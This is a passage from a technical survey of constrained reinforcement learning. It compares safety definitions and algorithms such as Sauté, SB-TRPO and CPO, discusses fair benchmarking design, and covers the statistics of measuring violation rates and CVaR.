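Sauté differed from its baselines in more than its definition of safety. Only Sauté's policies received the budget state. Its safety discount was 1, while the other methods' discount varied, with a default of 0.99. Sootla and colleagues tuned only TRPO-Lagrangian on the double pendulum and reacher, and only Sauté on Safety Gym.

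The discount probably mattered little on reacher, because CPO's mean cost there was 9.95, almost exactly the budget of 10. A discounted limit would have let the raw cost settle above 10.

When the budget state was removed from Sauté in an ablation, costs on the double pendulum fell far below the budget and task performance became much worse. Sootla and colleagues suggest that the policy kept costs low as a precaution because it no longer had information about how much budget remained. On a single pendulum, where every test started from nearly the same position, removing the budget state did little harm. (The figure's caption swaps the two pendulums, but this explanation fits only the version in the text.) The budget state therefore helped Sauté earn reward, while the penalty for exceeding the budget kept it safe, since Sauté behaved like unconstrained TRPO without that penalty.

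The ablation doesn't show how the baselines would have performed with a budget state. Sootla and colleagues added one to PPO-Lagrangian in their second paper, on Simmer, and tested it on the single pendulum. Its mean cost then almost never exceeded the limit, while plain PPO-Lagrangian had trouble converging with the same settings. A budget state also made a PID-controlled penalty more stable on the task with the fixed hazard. A method that constrains the mean can therefore benefit from a budget state, but these results are mean costs, so they don't show how many individual episodes went over budget.

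Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, ran a cleaner test. They varied the budget state and the constraint separately within one algorithm based on SAC. Their strict constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-d)^+\bigr] \le 0,$$

which is an almost-sure constraint because the excess can't be negative, although training allowed a small tolerance. These are their results on CarGoal1 with a budget of 25, from 1,000 test episodes for each of five seeds:

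| Budget state | Constraint | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Mean | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Yes | Mean | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Yes | Strict | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

Adding the budget state alone changed little. Replacing the constraint reduced the share of episodes over budget from about a third to less than 1%, and lowered the return by 18%. This is good evidence that the definition itself can produce the kind of safety gap Sauté showed. Some of the lost return may come from a failure of training, because the strict policy used only 2.9 of its 25 units of budget on average.

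Sauté did not repeat its near-perfect record on harder tasks. *SteinGate* includes a rerun of Sauté and CPO with a limit of 25, six seeds and the same network sizes. In the last fifth of training, Sauté kept more than 99% of episodes within the limit on two Circle tasks, but only 56% on PointGoal1 and 58% on CarGoal1. CPO kept 26% within the limit on both Goal tasks. In the original Safety Gym test, Sootla and colleagues used a fixed hazard to avoid problems that no policy could solve.

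### Ten methods with a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues set the limit of ten existing methods to 0 and compared them with their own method, SB-TRPO. They chose 0 because the expected-cost and almost-sure constraints allow the same policies at that limit.

SB-TRPO has no cost limit to set. At each update, it computes two steps within the trust region, one that raises reward the most and one that lowers cost the most. It then mixes them, using just enough of the cost step to achieve a fraction $\beta$ of the largest possible cost reduction. Suppose the cost step would lower cost by 8 and the reward step would raise cost by 2. With $\beta = 0.75$, the mixture must lower cost by 6, so it consists of 80% of the cost step and 20% of the reward step. With $\beta = 1$, the update would use only the cost step, as in CPO's recovery.

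A limit of zero disrupts the usual Lagrangian penalty, whose update becomes

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,J_C(\pi).$$

The mean cost $J_C(\pi)$ can't be negative, so the penalty rises after any batch with even one unsafe step and otherwise stays the same. Because it never falls, a policy that has become safe keeps the penalty that built up while it was unsafe. Wagner and colleagues note that the outcome then depends heavily on the penalty's starting value, since a low value may permit unsafe behaviour and a high one may make the policy permanently overcautious.

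Moghimi and Ávila Pires face the same problem with their strict constraint. They subtract a small tolerance from the measured excess before each update, so the penalty can fall when the policy is almost safe. A small positive cost limit would do the same for the Lagrangian baselines.

CPO has no such penalty, but a limit of zero also hinders it, because it stays in recovery until a single update can bring the predicted cost to zero. Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between each update and the direction that raises reward fastest. On the Car Circle task, the angles for CPO were around 90 degrees or more, so its updates mostly left reward unchanged or reduced it. The angles for SB-TRPO were mostly 60 to 70 degrees.

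The experiments covered seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 20 million training steps and five seeds, and used level 2, the hardest, for the navigation tasks. The table gives the mean reward and the safety probability (the share of episodes with no cost) for SB-TRPO and four of the baselines. C-TRPO is a variant of CPO that reshapes the trust region to contain only safe policies, and CUP projects each update back towards the cost limit.

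| Method | Point Goal | Point Push | Car Circle | Swimmer Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 / 68% | 0.43 / 79% | 7.5 / 99% | 49 / 98% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 / 79% | −0.65 / 78% | 13 / 81% | 21 / 33% |
| CPO | −1.5 / 86% | −1.6 / 77% | 0.96 / 99% | −3.8 / 99% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 / 88% | −1.7 / 83% | 0.56 / 97% | −18 / 97% |
| CUP | 7.2 / 15% | 0.18 / 67% | 9.6 / 75% | 38 / 90% |

CPO and C-TRPO became fairly safe but stopped doing the task. On Point Goal, a robot that stood still would have earned more reward than either. CUP kept doing the task but stayed unsafe. SB-TRPO offers the most useful compromise in this group, but on Point Goal about a third of its episodes still had some cost. Its mean cost there was 18, which is under the usual limit of 25 but far from zero, while C-TRPO's was 8.7. C-TRPO therefore did better on this task if the aim is to minimise cost first and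 maximise reward second, as in Wagner and colleagues' theorem.

The low rewards on the Goal tasks may result more from training than from the tasks themselves. On the level-2 Car Goal task, SB-TRPO earned a reward of 2.1 at a mean cost of 18. Moghimi and Ávila Pires, using a different base algorithm, report a reward of 12.5 at a mean cost of 17.2 on the same task.

### Lower mean cost but more unsafe episodes

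On Swimmer Velocity, which method is safer depends on the measure. CUP had a lower mean cost than SB-TRPO (0.14 versus 0.87), but more of its episodes had some cost (10% versus 2%). Dividing the mean cost by the share of unsafe episodes gives an average cost per unsafe episode of about 1.4 for CUP and about 44 for SB-TRPO. As with policies F and G, the better choice depends on whether harm grows with each unsafe step or the first one is already catastrophic.

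P3O earned a mean reward of 110 on this task at a mean cost of 0.22. Both figures are better than SB-TRPO's, but 12% of P3O's episodes had some cost.

It is hard to tell whether these reversals would recur with new seeds. Wagner and colleagues say their standard deviations measure variability across seeds, and they report a mean cost of 0.87 for SB-TRPO with a standard deviation of 3.24. Five non-negative per-seed costs with that mean can't have a standard deviation above about 1.95, so the published figure must include variation from another source.

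### A score that can reward violations

Wagner and colleagues also introduce a combined score, the *safe reward*. It is the mean return after setting the return of every episode with any cost to zero:

$$\text{safe reward} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\mathbf{1}[C_i = 0].$$

The score counts any episode with a violation as zero. This lowers the score as intended when returns are positive, but raises it when they are negative. A policy that earns −2 in every episode has a safe reward of −2 if it never incurs a cost, −1 if it does so in half of its episodes, and 0 if it always does. On Point Push, this effect gave CPO a safe reward of −1.2, higher than its mean reward of −1.6.

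The Swimmer Velocity results are more extreme. With a limit of 15, TRPO-Lagrangian incurred cost in every episode, so its safe reward was 0. CPO with a limit of 0 had no cost in 99% of episodes but a safe reward of −3.8. Safe reward alone would rank TRPO-Lagrangian above CPO, even though it was never safe. Wagner and colleagues guard against this by reporting the safety probability alongside the safe reward, marking negative values, and highlighting a safe reward only if at least half of the method's episodes had no cost.

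Even with positive returns, the score depends on where zero is on the reward scale. Adding 20 to every episode's return wouldn't change which policy has the highest mean return, but on Point Goal it would raise SB-TRPO's safe reward from 1.6 to 15.2 and TRPO-Lagrangian's from 0.09 to 15.9, reversing their order. A lexicographic ranking, by safety probability and then by reward, avoids this problem.

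*SteinGate* uses a different score, the mean return of the episodes that stay within budget. A violation can't raise this score merely by replacing a negative return with zero, but the score doesn't account for how rare the safe episodes are. On PointGoal1, CPO had the highest score, 19.2, although only 26% of its episodes were within budget. Multiplying each method's score by its share of episodes within budget gives about 5.0 for CPO, 8.0 for Sauté, 9.6 for SteinGate and 10.6 for Simmer, so CPO falls from first place to fourth.

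### The rerun with a limit of 15

Wagner and colleagues also ran four of the baselines with a limit of 15. The table shows the safe reward and safety probability for two of them, with SB-TRPO for comparison:

| Method | Limit | Point Goal | Point Push | Car Circle | Swimmer Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | none | 1.6 / 68% | 0.33 / 79% | 7.5 / 99% | 48 / 98% |
| CPO | 0 | −1.3 / 86% | −1.2 / 77% | 0.96 / 99% | −3.8 / 99% |
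| CPO | 15 | 0.29 / 69% | 0.24 / 61% | 8.3 / 54% | 0.0 / 0.1% |
| C-TRPO | 0 | −2.2 / 88% | −1.4 / 83% | 0.54 / 97% | −18 / 97% |
| C-TRPO | 15 | 1.2 / 66% | 0.48 / 58% | 11 / 69% | 0.1 / 0.9% |

The paper concludes that the higher limit made the baselines less safe without a comparable gain in reward. This is clearly true on Swimmer Velocity, where almost every episode had some cost under the higher limit. But a policy with a cost of 15 in every episode exactly meets a mean limit of 15, so a safety probability near zero is not evidence that training failed.

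On Point Goal, the rerun weakens the case for SB-TRPO. C-TRPO rose from −2.2 to 1.2 and ended close to SB-TRPO on both measures. RCPO, another Lagrangian method, reached 1.0 with 71% of episodes free of cost. The limit of 15 is close to SB-TRPO's mean cost of 18 on this task, so the two kinds of method targeted similar costs. On Car Circle and Swimmer Velocity, SB-TRPO's mean costs were 0.28 and 0.87, so a limit of 15 allowed the baselines far more cost than SB-TRPO incurred. A limit of 1 would have been a closer match on those two tasks.

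Wagner and colleagues estimate that the cost needed for learning to progress is about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on Point Push and well below 1 on the velocity and circle tasks. They didn't use these estimates to set each task's limit for the baselines.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Wagner and colleagues defend the zero limit by arguing that any serious collision is unacceptable and that a zero limit removes the need to tune a positive one for each task. This is a sound argument for the test, because a buyer who needs zero contact cares about how a method performs, regardless of what it was designed to do.

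The objection is that the baselines are designed for positive limits, and Wagner and colleagues didn't adapt them to a limit of zero. They changed only the limit and kept the SafePO library's other default settings, including a starting penalty of 0.001 and a penalty learning rate of 0.035 for the Lagrangian methods. For SB-TRPO, they searched values of $\beta$ from 0.6 to 0.9. The search probably gave SB-TRPO only a small advantage, because they used the same value for every task and SB-TRPO outperformed most baselines across the whole range.

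Other differences may matter more. SB-TRPO used 50 iterations to compute each step and up to 100 attempts in its line search, while CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian used 15 of each. The main SB-TRPO results also come from a version without learned critics. With critics and $\beta = 0.8$, its safe reward on Swimmer Velocity was 18 instead of 48, at the same safety probability. So at least part of its lead on that task comes from how it estimates returns rather than how it balances reward and cost.

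Default settings can ruin a baseline's results even when its definition of safety matches the test. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a higher learning rate for the policy reduced SAC-Lagrangian's return on PointGoal1 to about zero. *EigenSafe* (2025) acknowledges that its baselines come from a slightly different setting, so it changed them as little as possible and gave them all the same hyperparameters. This treats the baselines equally, but settings that suit one method may be poor for another.

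The SB-TRPO results therefore give good reason to doubt that a standard library method will learn a useful policy when its limit is set to zero. They are weaker evidence that SB-TRPO is the better algorithm, because tuning a small positive limit for each task is an obvious way to give the baselines nearly the same target. The opposite test, running SB-TRPO with a positive limit, isn't available because SB-TRPO doesn't directly support one.

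A strict method can also appear in a comparison designed for looser ones. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* gives every baseline a budget of 25 except RESPO, which keeps the zero-cost threshold built into its formulation. A lower reward for RESPO would therefore partly reflect its stricter target.

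## Setting up a fair comparison

It helps to write down the claim before choosing an experiment to support it. If the claim is that one algorithm solves its training problem better than another, both need the same definition of safety and the same threshold. If the claim is that one definition suits the application better, the algorithm should stay the same while the definition changes. If the claim is that one finished system is safer in use, each team can build its system as it likes, because the constraint used in training doesn't matter to a buyer. The systems should then be compared on a measure of harm based on the application.

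The scoring measure also limits what a result can show. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) presents a method that uses recorded data to learn which states still allow safe behaviour at every later step. The paper scores this method by its benchmark's usual rule, which compares the mean episode cost with a limit, and notes that the results therefore show safety on average rather than at every step.

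### Comparing algorithms under one definition

The simplest design gives every method the same constraint, including the same budget, tail size and discounting, and ranks the methods that meet it by reward. A difference in reward between two methods then reflects how well each one trains, provided the tuning was fair.

The algorithm in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021), SDPO, accepts a limit on the mean cost, the CVaR, the variance or the probability of reaching a bad state. Zhang and Weng compared it with a CVaR method under a CVaR limit, with a variance method under a variance limit, and with CPO and two other methods under a limit on mean cost. All agents, including the unconstrained one, started from a safe policy. SDPO would have had an advantage if only it had started from one. It needs a safe start because its objective contains the logarithm of the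 margin left below the limit, which is undefined once a policy exceeds the limit.

This design can't show whether the definition was a good choice. Some definitions also have few methods to compare. Jiang, Mai and colleagues derived a version of their method for chance constraints but reported no results for it, because they knew of no existing method to compare it with (*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, 2023).

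Two constraints with the same name may also differ. Zhang and Weng compute CVaR separately for each starting state and then average the results, which can make a policy look safer than computing CVaR across all episodes would.

### Changing only the definition

A test of different safety definitions should use one base algorithm and change only the constraint. He, Huang and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*. They rebuilt five constrained methods on TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, and trained them to drive a simulated robot among eight obstacles. All five methods had the same network size, reward, cost signal and rule for ending an episode.

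| Method | Constraint | Budget state | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | Mean cost | No | 64% | 36% |
| RCPO | Mean cost | No | 90% | 4% |
| WCSAC | CVaR | No | 88% | 12% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | Yes | 76% | 24% |
| VIA | CVaR | Yes | 98.3% | 1.7% |

VIA is He and colleagues' own method, and they credit its lead to CVaR constraints. The table supports this only weakly, because RCPO, a mean-cost method, had fewer collisions than two of the three CVaR methods. The collision rate averaged 20% for the mean-cost methods and about 13% for the CVaR methods, but it varied by more than 20 percentage points within each group. The methods still differed in how they estimated and penalised cost, in whether the policy received a budget state, and in the settings taken from their original papers.

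The same paper includes a cleaner test that changed only the tail size in VIA. The collision rate was 12% when VIA constrained the worst 90% of episodes, 10% for the worst half and 1.7% for the worst tenth. The cost limit stayed at 10 throughout, so a smaller tail was also a stricter requirement. A lower limit on the larger tail might have reduced collisions just as much, so an experiment should vary the threshold as well as the definition.

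Some algorithms make it easy to switch definitions. Jiang and colleagues give the policy the cost so far as an input and subtract a penalty from the reward when an episode goes over budget. The form of the penalty determines the constraint:

| Total penalty for an episode over budget | Corresponding constraint |
|---|---|
| The same amount, however large the excess | Chance constraint |
| $\lambda$ times the excess, $C - d$ | Limit on the mean excess, which is related to CVaR |
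| Infinite | Almost-sure constraint |

The experimenter sets the penalty weight $\lambda$, not the permitted probability $\delta$. An optimal policy for a given $\lambda$ solves the chance-constrained problem for *some* $\delta$, but the experimenter must measure the policy to find out which. For expected-cost constraints, Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty keeps the mean cost within its limit, but not that the resulting policy is the best one within that limit. An ordinary Lagrangian method therefore represents the expected-cost definition more fairly.

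The base algorithm may also suit one definition better than another. On the easiest level of CRAX's Humanoid Height task, Tomilin and colleagues report a reward of 4,988 for SAC-Lagrangian and 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian, although both constrain expected cost. Repeating the experiment with a second base algorithm is therefore a worthwhile check on whether the definitions still rank in the same order.

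The environment needs some randomness too. If the starting state, the policy and the environment are all deterministic, every episode has the same cost, so the mean, the CVaR and the maximum are equal. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) addresses this by adding noise to every action during training and evaluation, with a standard deviation of 5% of the action range.

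### Comparing reward at equal measured safety

A limit of 25 on the mean and a limit of 25 on the CVaR are different requirements, so equal thresholds don't make a comparison fair. The alternative is to train each method at several thresholds, measure all the policies in the same way, and compare the rewards of policies that turned out equally safe. This gives each method's reward-safety frontier. Suppose the measure is the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes:

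| Method | Training limit | Mean cost of the worst tenth | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 5 | 18 | 9 |
| Expected cost | 10 | 30 | 13 |
| Expected cost | 25 | 80 | 18 |
| CVaR | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| CVaR | 25 | 30 | 15 |
| CVaR | 50 | 60 | 17 |

The expected-cost method earns more reward than the CVaR method (18 against 15) when both are trained with a limit of 25, but the CVaR method earns more (15 against 13) when the two are compared at a measured tail cost of 30.

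Tetteh and Fleming do the reverse and compare the tail costs of policies with similar returns, which they call "held return". *BCPPO* (2026), which proposes a tail-aware version of PPO, shows why one threshold per method is often not enough. In that paper, one method dominates another if its return is no lower, its CVaR is no higher, and at least one of the two is better. BCPPO dominated the other method in 13 of 30 comparisons. In the other 17, one method had the higher return and the other had the lower CVaR, so neither dominated. Testing more thresholds would show which method has the higher return at the same CVaR.

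Points on a frontier can be joined with straight lines when safety is measured by mean cost or violation rate, because an agent can reach any point on the line by picking one of two policies at random at the start of each episode. For CVaR, the line usually isn't achievable. If one policy always has a cost of 0 and another always has a cost of 40, choosing between them with equal probability gives an average cost of 40 in the worst tenth of episodes, while the midpoint of the line is 20. With a tail measure, the frontier should therefore use only policies that someone has trained and measured.

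This design needs many training runs. A method tested at more thresholds has more chances to produce a lucky result, so every method should use the same number of thresholds, and each point should be an average over random seeds.

### Scoring every method on every definition

Scoring trained policies by several definitions of safety requires no further training. The experimenter records the cost of every test episode, then fills in a table with a row for each policy and a column for each measure, like the earlier table of policies A to E. *BCPPO* reports return, mean cost and CVaR separately. Of its 175 final policies, 18 met the limit on mean cost but exceeded it on CVaR, so a table of mean costs alone would have listed them as safe.

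A fair comparison starts by checking whether each method met its own constraint. If a CVaR method violated its CVaR limit, its other scores come from a failed training run and give little information about CVaR constraints.

One method rarely does best in every column of a matrix. With five columns, most methods will do well in at least one, and their developers can advertise that result. The experimenter should therefore choose the main column before training starts.

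### Including a problem with a known optimum

In a small environment where the best policy under each safety definition can be computed, researchers can separate the reward lost because of the definition from the reward lost because training fell short of that policy. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) provide nine planning problems in *SafeOR-Gym*, such as scheduling power generators, and use an optimisation solver to find the best reward. They count a problem as reasonably solved if a trained method's reward is within 35% of that optimum and its cost is below 25.

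However, the solver enforced every constraint strictly, while the trained methods had a cost budget of 25. The best reward achievable within that budget may be higher than the solver's optimum, so comparing the trained methods with the solver can understate how far they fall short. A comparison of safety definitions needs a separate optimum for each definition.

The grid world used by Jiang and colleagues would work well if each pit had a fixed cost. In their version, an agent crosses an eight-by-eight grid to reach a goal, and 5% of its moves are random. It earns 100 at the goal, loses 1 per step, and incurs a random cost between 1 and 1.5 in each pit. With a fixed cost of 1 and a budget of 2, the remaining budget would have only four values: 2, 1, 0 and overspent. The 64 cells would become 256 states at each of the 200 time steps, few enough to solve the problem exactly.

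The exact methods mentioned earlier then give the optimum under the expected-cost and chance constraints. Dynamic programming gives the best policy that meets the almost-sure constraint, or shows that none exists. For the CVaR constraint, fixing the threshold $\nu$ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula leaves a linear programme. With whole-number costs and $d = 2$, this programme needs solving only for $\nu = 0$, 1 and 2, and the best of the three solutions is the optimum.

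A method that falls far short of its own optimum on a grid of 64 cells probably has a bug, poor settings or a different definition of safety from the one given in its paper. However, results on such a small grid don't predict how a neural network will control a robot.

### Equalising everything except the definition

Some methods give the policy the budget state as an input and others don't, and this difference is the easiest to overlook. The best solution is to run each definition with and without that input. If that takes too many runs, every policy should receive it. In the test by Moghimi and Ávila Pires, adding it changed an expected-cost method very little.

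All methods should have the same undiscounted target. A critic can still use discounting to stabilize learning, as long as the penalty update uses the undiscounted costs of finished episodes. VIA (He et al.) does this. Any budget state should subtract costs without discounting.

Episodes should end under the same conditions for every method. Zhang and Weng modified one Safety Gym task so that entering a hazard incurred a cost of 1 and ended the episode, and they limited the mean of this cost to 0.1. This is the same as limiting the chance of entering a hazard to 10%, so this version of the task can't be used to compare expected-cost and chance constraints on that cost. Methods should also handle time limits in the same way, because otherwise their critics learn different quantities. In Tetteh and Fleming's code, the critic's target includes no future reward or cost after a true ending, but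 it does include an estimate of them when the time limit cuts an episode short.

The policy networks should be the same size, apart from any extra input. The critics may have to differ, since a tail-aware method has to learn more about the cost. *BCPPO*, for example, trains five cost critics but needs only the policy network after training. Such differences are acceptable if the paper reports the extra computation.

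Every method should train for the same number of environment steps. When Tetteh and Fleming gave OQ-SAC half as many steps on HalfCheetah as its simplified versions, they warned that the returns weren't comparable. Algorithms that reuse stored experience learn from each step several times. Tomilin and colleagues control this by having SAC reuse each step 16 times on average.

### Tuning each method equally

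Giving every method the same hyperparameters may seem fair, but it can decide the ranking. Tomilin and colleagues varied the entropy coefficient, which encourages random exploration, on the easiest level of Point Push. These are the rewards, from runs whose mean costs were all between 21 and 27:

| Entropy coefficient | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 53.5 |
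| 0.005 | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| 0.02 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |

FOCOPS is far ahead when the value is 0 and far behind when it is 0.02, so an experimenter who used the same value for all four methods could have produced either result.

It is fairer to tune every method with the same number of configurations, seeds and training steps. The search should include general settings as well as safety settings. In the CRAX sweeps, general settings such as the entropy coefficient usually affected reward much more than safety settings did. Setting a penalty weight by hand for each task also counts as tuning. Tetteh and Fleming set OQ-SAC's weight to between 0.06 and 30, depending on the task, while the Lagrangian baselines adjusted theirs during training.

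The statistic used to choose the best configuration also matters. Suppose a method that limits CVaR to 25 has two candidate configurations. The first earns a reward of 20, with a mean cost of 15 and a CVaR of 90. The second earns a reward of 17, with a mean cost of 10 and a CVaR of 24. Choosing the highest reward among configurations with a mean cost below 25 would select the first, which violates the method's own constraint. Each method's configuration should therefore be chosen using its own constraint for claims about algorithms or definitions, but all teams should use the application's measure for claims about finished systems. The chosen configuration should then be trained again with new seeds, because the best result of a search is partly luck.

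### Choosing the measure and the threshold

The threshold should come from the application. Suppose a delivery robot has a foam bumper that needs replacing after any trip with more than 25 steps of contact. The robot makes 100 trips a week, and the operator can replace the bumper five times in that period. If cost counts steps of contact, at most 5% of trips may have a cost above 25. This sets the measure, the budget and the permitted probability before training.

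Fixing these numbers in advance prevents anyone from adjusting them to favour a method. Training an unconstrained agent first is still sensible, to check whether it already meets the requirement. If it does, as PPO did in some CRAX environments, the right response is to change the task and keep the threshold.

Comparing methods at "equal measured safety" still requires someone to choose a measure, and each measure favours a definition of safety. For example, using the violation rate favours methods that train on it, as in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues.

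Ramanujam and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they don't have to decide how much reward a unit of safety is worth. They score each method as a weighted difference between reward and constraint violation, repeat this for 101 weights, and favour the method that wins over the widest range of weights. But they use the same measure of violation for every weight, so researchers still have to choose that measure.

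It is best to choose the measure according to the harm. The share of trips above 25 matters here because of the bumpers, regardless of which definition of safety it favours. If the operator also pays for each step of contact, the average weekly bill may be a better measure. When two measures are both reasonable, the experimenter can draw a frontier for each. The choice between them matters only if a different method leads on each frontier, in which case the operator has to decide which harm matters more, and further training runs cannot settle that.

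### A plan with 200 runs per task

Suppose the aim is to find the best definition of safety for the delivery robot. The plan is to use one base algorithm, give every policy a budget state, and train policies under each of four definitions at five thresholds. The main measure is the share of trips whose total cost exceeds 25.

| Definition | Training thresholds |
|---|---|
| Limit on the mean cost | 1.3, 2.7, 5.7, 12, 25 |
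| Limit on the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ | 25, 35, 50, 70, 100 |
| Permitted chance of a cost above 25 | 1.25%, 2.5%, 5%, 10%, 20% |
| Almost-sure budget | 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 |

The lowest mean limit guarantees the target. A trip over budget has a cost of at least 26, so if the mean cost is at most $0.05 \times 26 = 1.3$, no more than 5% of trips can go over budget. The lowest CVaR limit also guarantees the target. The higher limits test whether a looser constraint can meet the target with more reward. The almost-sure budgets below 25 leave a margin for imperfect training.

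With ten seeds, the number that Tomilin and colleagues use, the plan needs $4 \times 5 \times 10 = 200$ runs per task. Tuning adds another 144 runs if we try twelve configurations for each definition, with three seeds per configuration. On CRAX's Reacher Reach task, a run of 500 million steps took 13 minutes with PPO and 41 minutes with SAC on one H100 graphics processor. At those speeds, all 344 runs would take about three days with PPO or ten with SAC.

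None of the studies above follows this whole plan, but some follow parts of it. Jiang and colleagues built a method with interchangeable penalties, He and colleagues used a shared base algorithm, and Tomilin and colleagues trained one method at several cost limits. The other rules are inferred from problems in published comparisons. They include giving every policy a budget state, choosing hyperparameters by each method's own constraint, fixing the thresholds before training, and solving one small environment under all four definitions.

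If 200 runs are too many, the number of thresholds should be reduced first. Testing three per definition takes 120 runs. Another option is to run all 20 combinations with three seeds, which takes 60 runs, and then keep two thresholds per definition: the one with the violation rate closest to 5% from below and the one closest from above. Running these with ten new seeds each takes another 80 runs, for a total of 140. The final results should use only the new seeds, because a threshold may have looked good in the first stage by chance.

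A team choosing between only two definitions can drop the others and halve the original plan to 100 runs. Seeds should be the last thing to cut, since results can vary widely between them. Four definitions with three thresholds and five seeds need 60 runs, which is about the smallest plan that still gives a usable frontier for each definition.

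## Measuring and reporting the results

Evaluators use test episodes to decide whether the trained policy from each run is safe. Stricter definitions of safety require more episodes.

### How many episodes a claim needs

If a policy violates its constraint in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the chance that $n$ independent test episodes contain no violation is $(1-p)^n$. A policy that violates its constraint in 1% of episodes therefore has a 37% chance of completing 100 test episodes without a violation.

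Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound on the violation rate after a clean test:

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 episodes without a safety violation, the true violation rate could still be 3%. The table shows how many such episodes are needed to claim a lower rate with 95% confidence.

| Claim about the violation rate | Episodes needed if none is a violation | Episodes needed if one is |
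|---|---|---|
| At most 5% | 59 | 93 |
| At most 1% | 299 | 473 |
| At most 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| Exactly zero | no number is enough | the claim is false |

No finite test can show that a policy satisfies an almost-sure constraint, although one episode with a violation can show that it doesn't. A proof about the environment can establish that the constraint holds, as in the small problems that Castellano and colleagues solve. Without a proof, a paper can report only the number of episodes without a violation and the upper bound this implies on the probability of one.

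These numbers are also minimums, because they assume an almost perfect policy. A policy that violates its constraint in 4% of episodes satisfies a 5% limit, but evaluators need more than 1,000 test episodes for a 50% chance of showing this.

A CVaR estimate uses only the tail of the sample. With 100 episodes, the estimate at $\alpha = 0.1$ is the mean of the ten highest costs, and at $\alpha = 0.01$ it is the single highest cost. If a policy has a cost of 1,000 in 0.5% of episodes and zero in the rest, its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ is 500, but an estimate from 100 episodes is 0 about 61% of the time and 1,000 otherwise.

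*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves an error bound for costs between 0 and 1. The number of episodes, $n$, appears in the bound only in the product $\alpha n$, so 1,000 episodes at $\alpha = 0.01$ count the same as 100 at $\alpha = 0.1$. The bound also contains the true CVaR, so an experimenter can't compute the bound directly from test results.

### Intervals for a single policy

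For the **mean cost**, the usual 95% interval is

$$\bar C \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar C$ is the sample mean and $s$ is the standard deviation across episodes. Take the earlier policy that costs 0 in 80% of episodes and 120 in the rest. If 100 test episodes match those proportions, the mean is 24 and the standard deviation is 48, so the interval runs from about 15 to 33. The test can't tell whether the policy meets a limit of 25. With a true mean this close to the limit, it would take more than 6,000 episodes to have an even chance of confirming that it does.

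For a **probability**, the same formula fails when violations are rare. With no violations it gives an interval of zero width. Wilson's interval works better. With an observed rate $\hat p$ and $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If a policy violates a safety constraint in 3 of 100 episodes, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its true violation rate is 1.0% to 8.5%. The observed rate of 3% is below a limit of 5%, but the true rate may be above it.

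For the **CVaR**, Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula provides both an estimate and a standard error. *Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees* (2024) applies the formula to a sample by replacing the expectation with an average over the $n$ observed costs. Once the threshold $\nu$ is fixed, the estimate is $\nu$ plus an average divided by $\alpha$, so its standard error is approximately

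$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of } (C-\nu)^+}{\alpha\sqrt n}.$$

Suppose the ten highest costs in 100 episodes are 22, 24, 26, 28, 30, 34, 40, 48, 60 and 88, and the eleventh highest is 20. The mean of the ten highest is 40, which is the CVaR estimate at $\alpha = 0.1$. With $\nu = 20$, their excesses are 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 14, 20, 28, 40 and 68, and the other 90 episodes have an excess of zero. The standard deviation of all 100 excesses is 8.66, so the standard error is $8.66/(0.1 \times 10) = 8.66$, and the interval runs from 23 to 57. Because the interval extends below 25, the estimate of 40 doesn't firmly show that the policy breaks a CVaR limit of 25.

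This interval assumes that the unseen part of the tail looks like the part in the sample. An upper bound without that assumption is much higher. Let $m$ be the highest cost in the test and $b$ the highest cost possible. With 95% confidence, at most about $3/n$ of all episodes cost more than $m$, and none costs more than $b$, so

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha \le m + \frac{3}{\alpha n}(b-m).$$

If an episode's cost can reach 1,000, the bound in the example is about 360. Guaranteeing a CVaR of at most 25 this way takes about 1,200 test episodes, all with zero cost.

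Published bounds can be even looser. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) derives CVaR bounds from the DKW inequality, which limits how far the sampled distribution can be from the true one at any point. With 100 episodes, the one-sided limit is about 12 percentage points. This is more than the worst 10% of episodes that CVaR averages over, so a simple upper bound built on it would be 1,000, the highest possible cost.

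### Why seeds need their own statistics

Every interval so far describes one trained policy. Training again with a new random seed produces another policy, which may be safe even if the first was not. Measuring how reliably a method produces safe policies therefore requires more seeds, because running more episodes only improves the measurement of a single policy.

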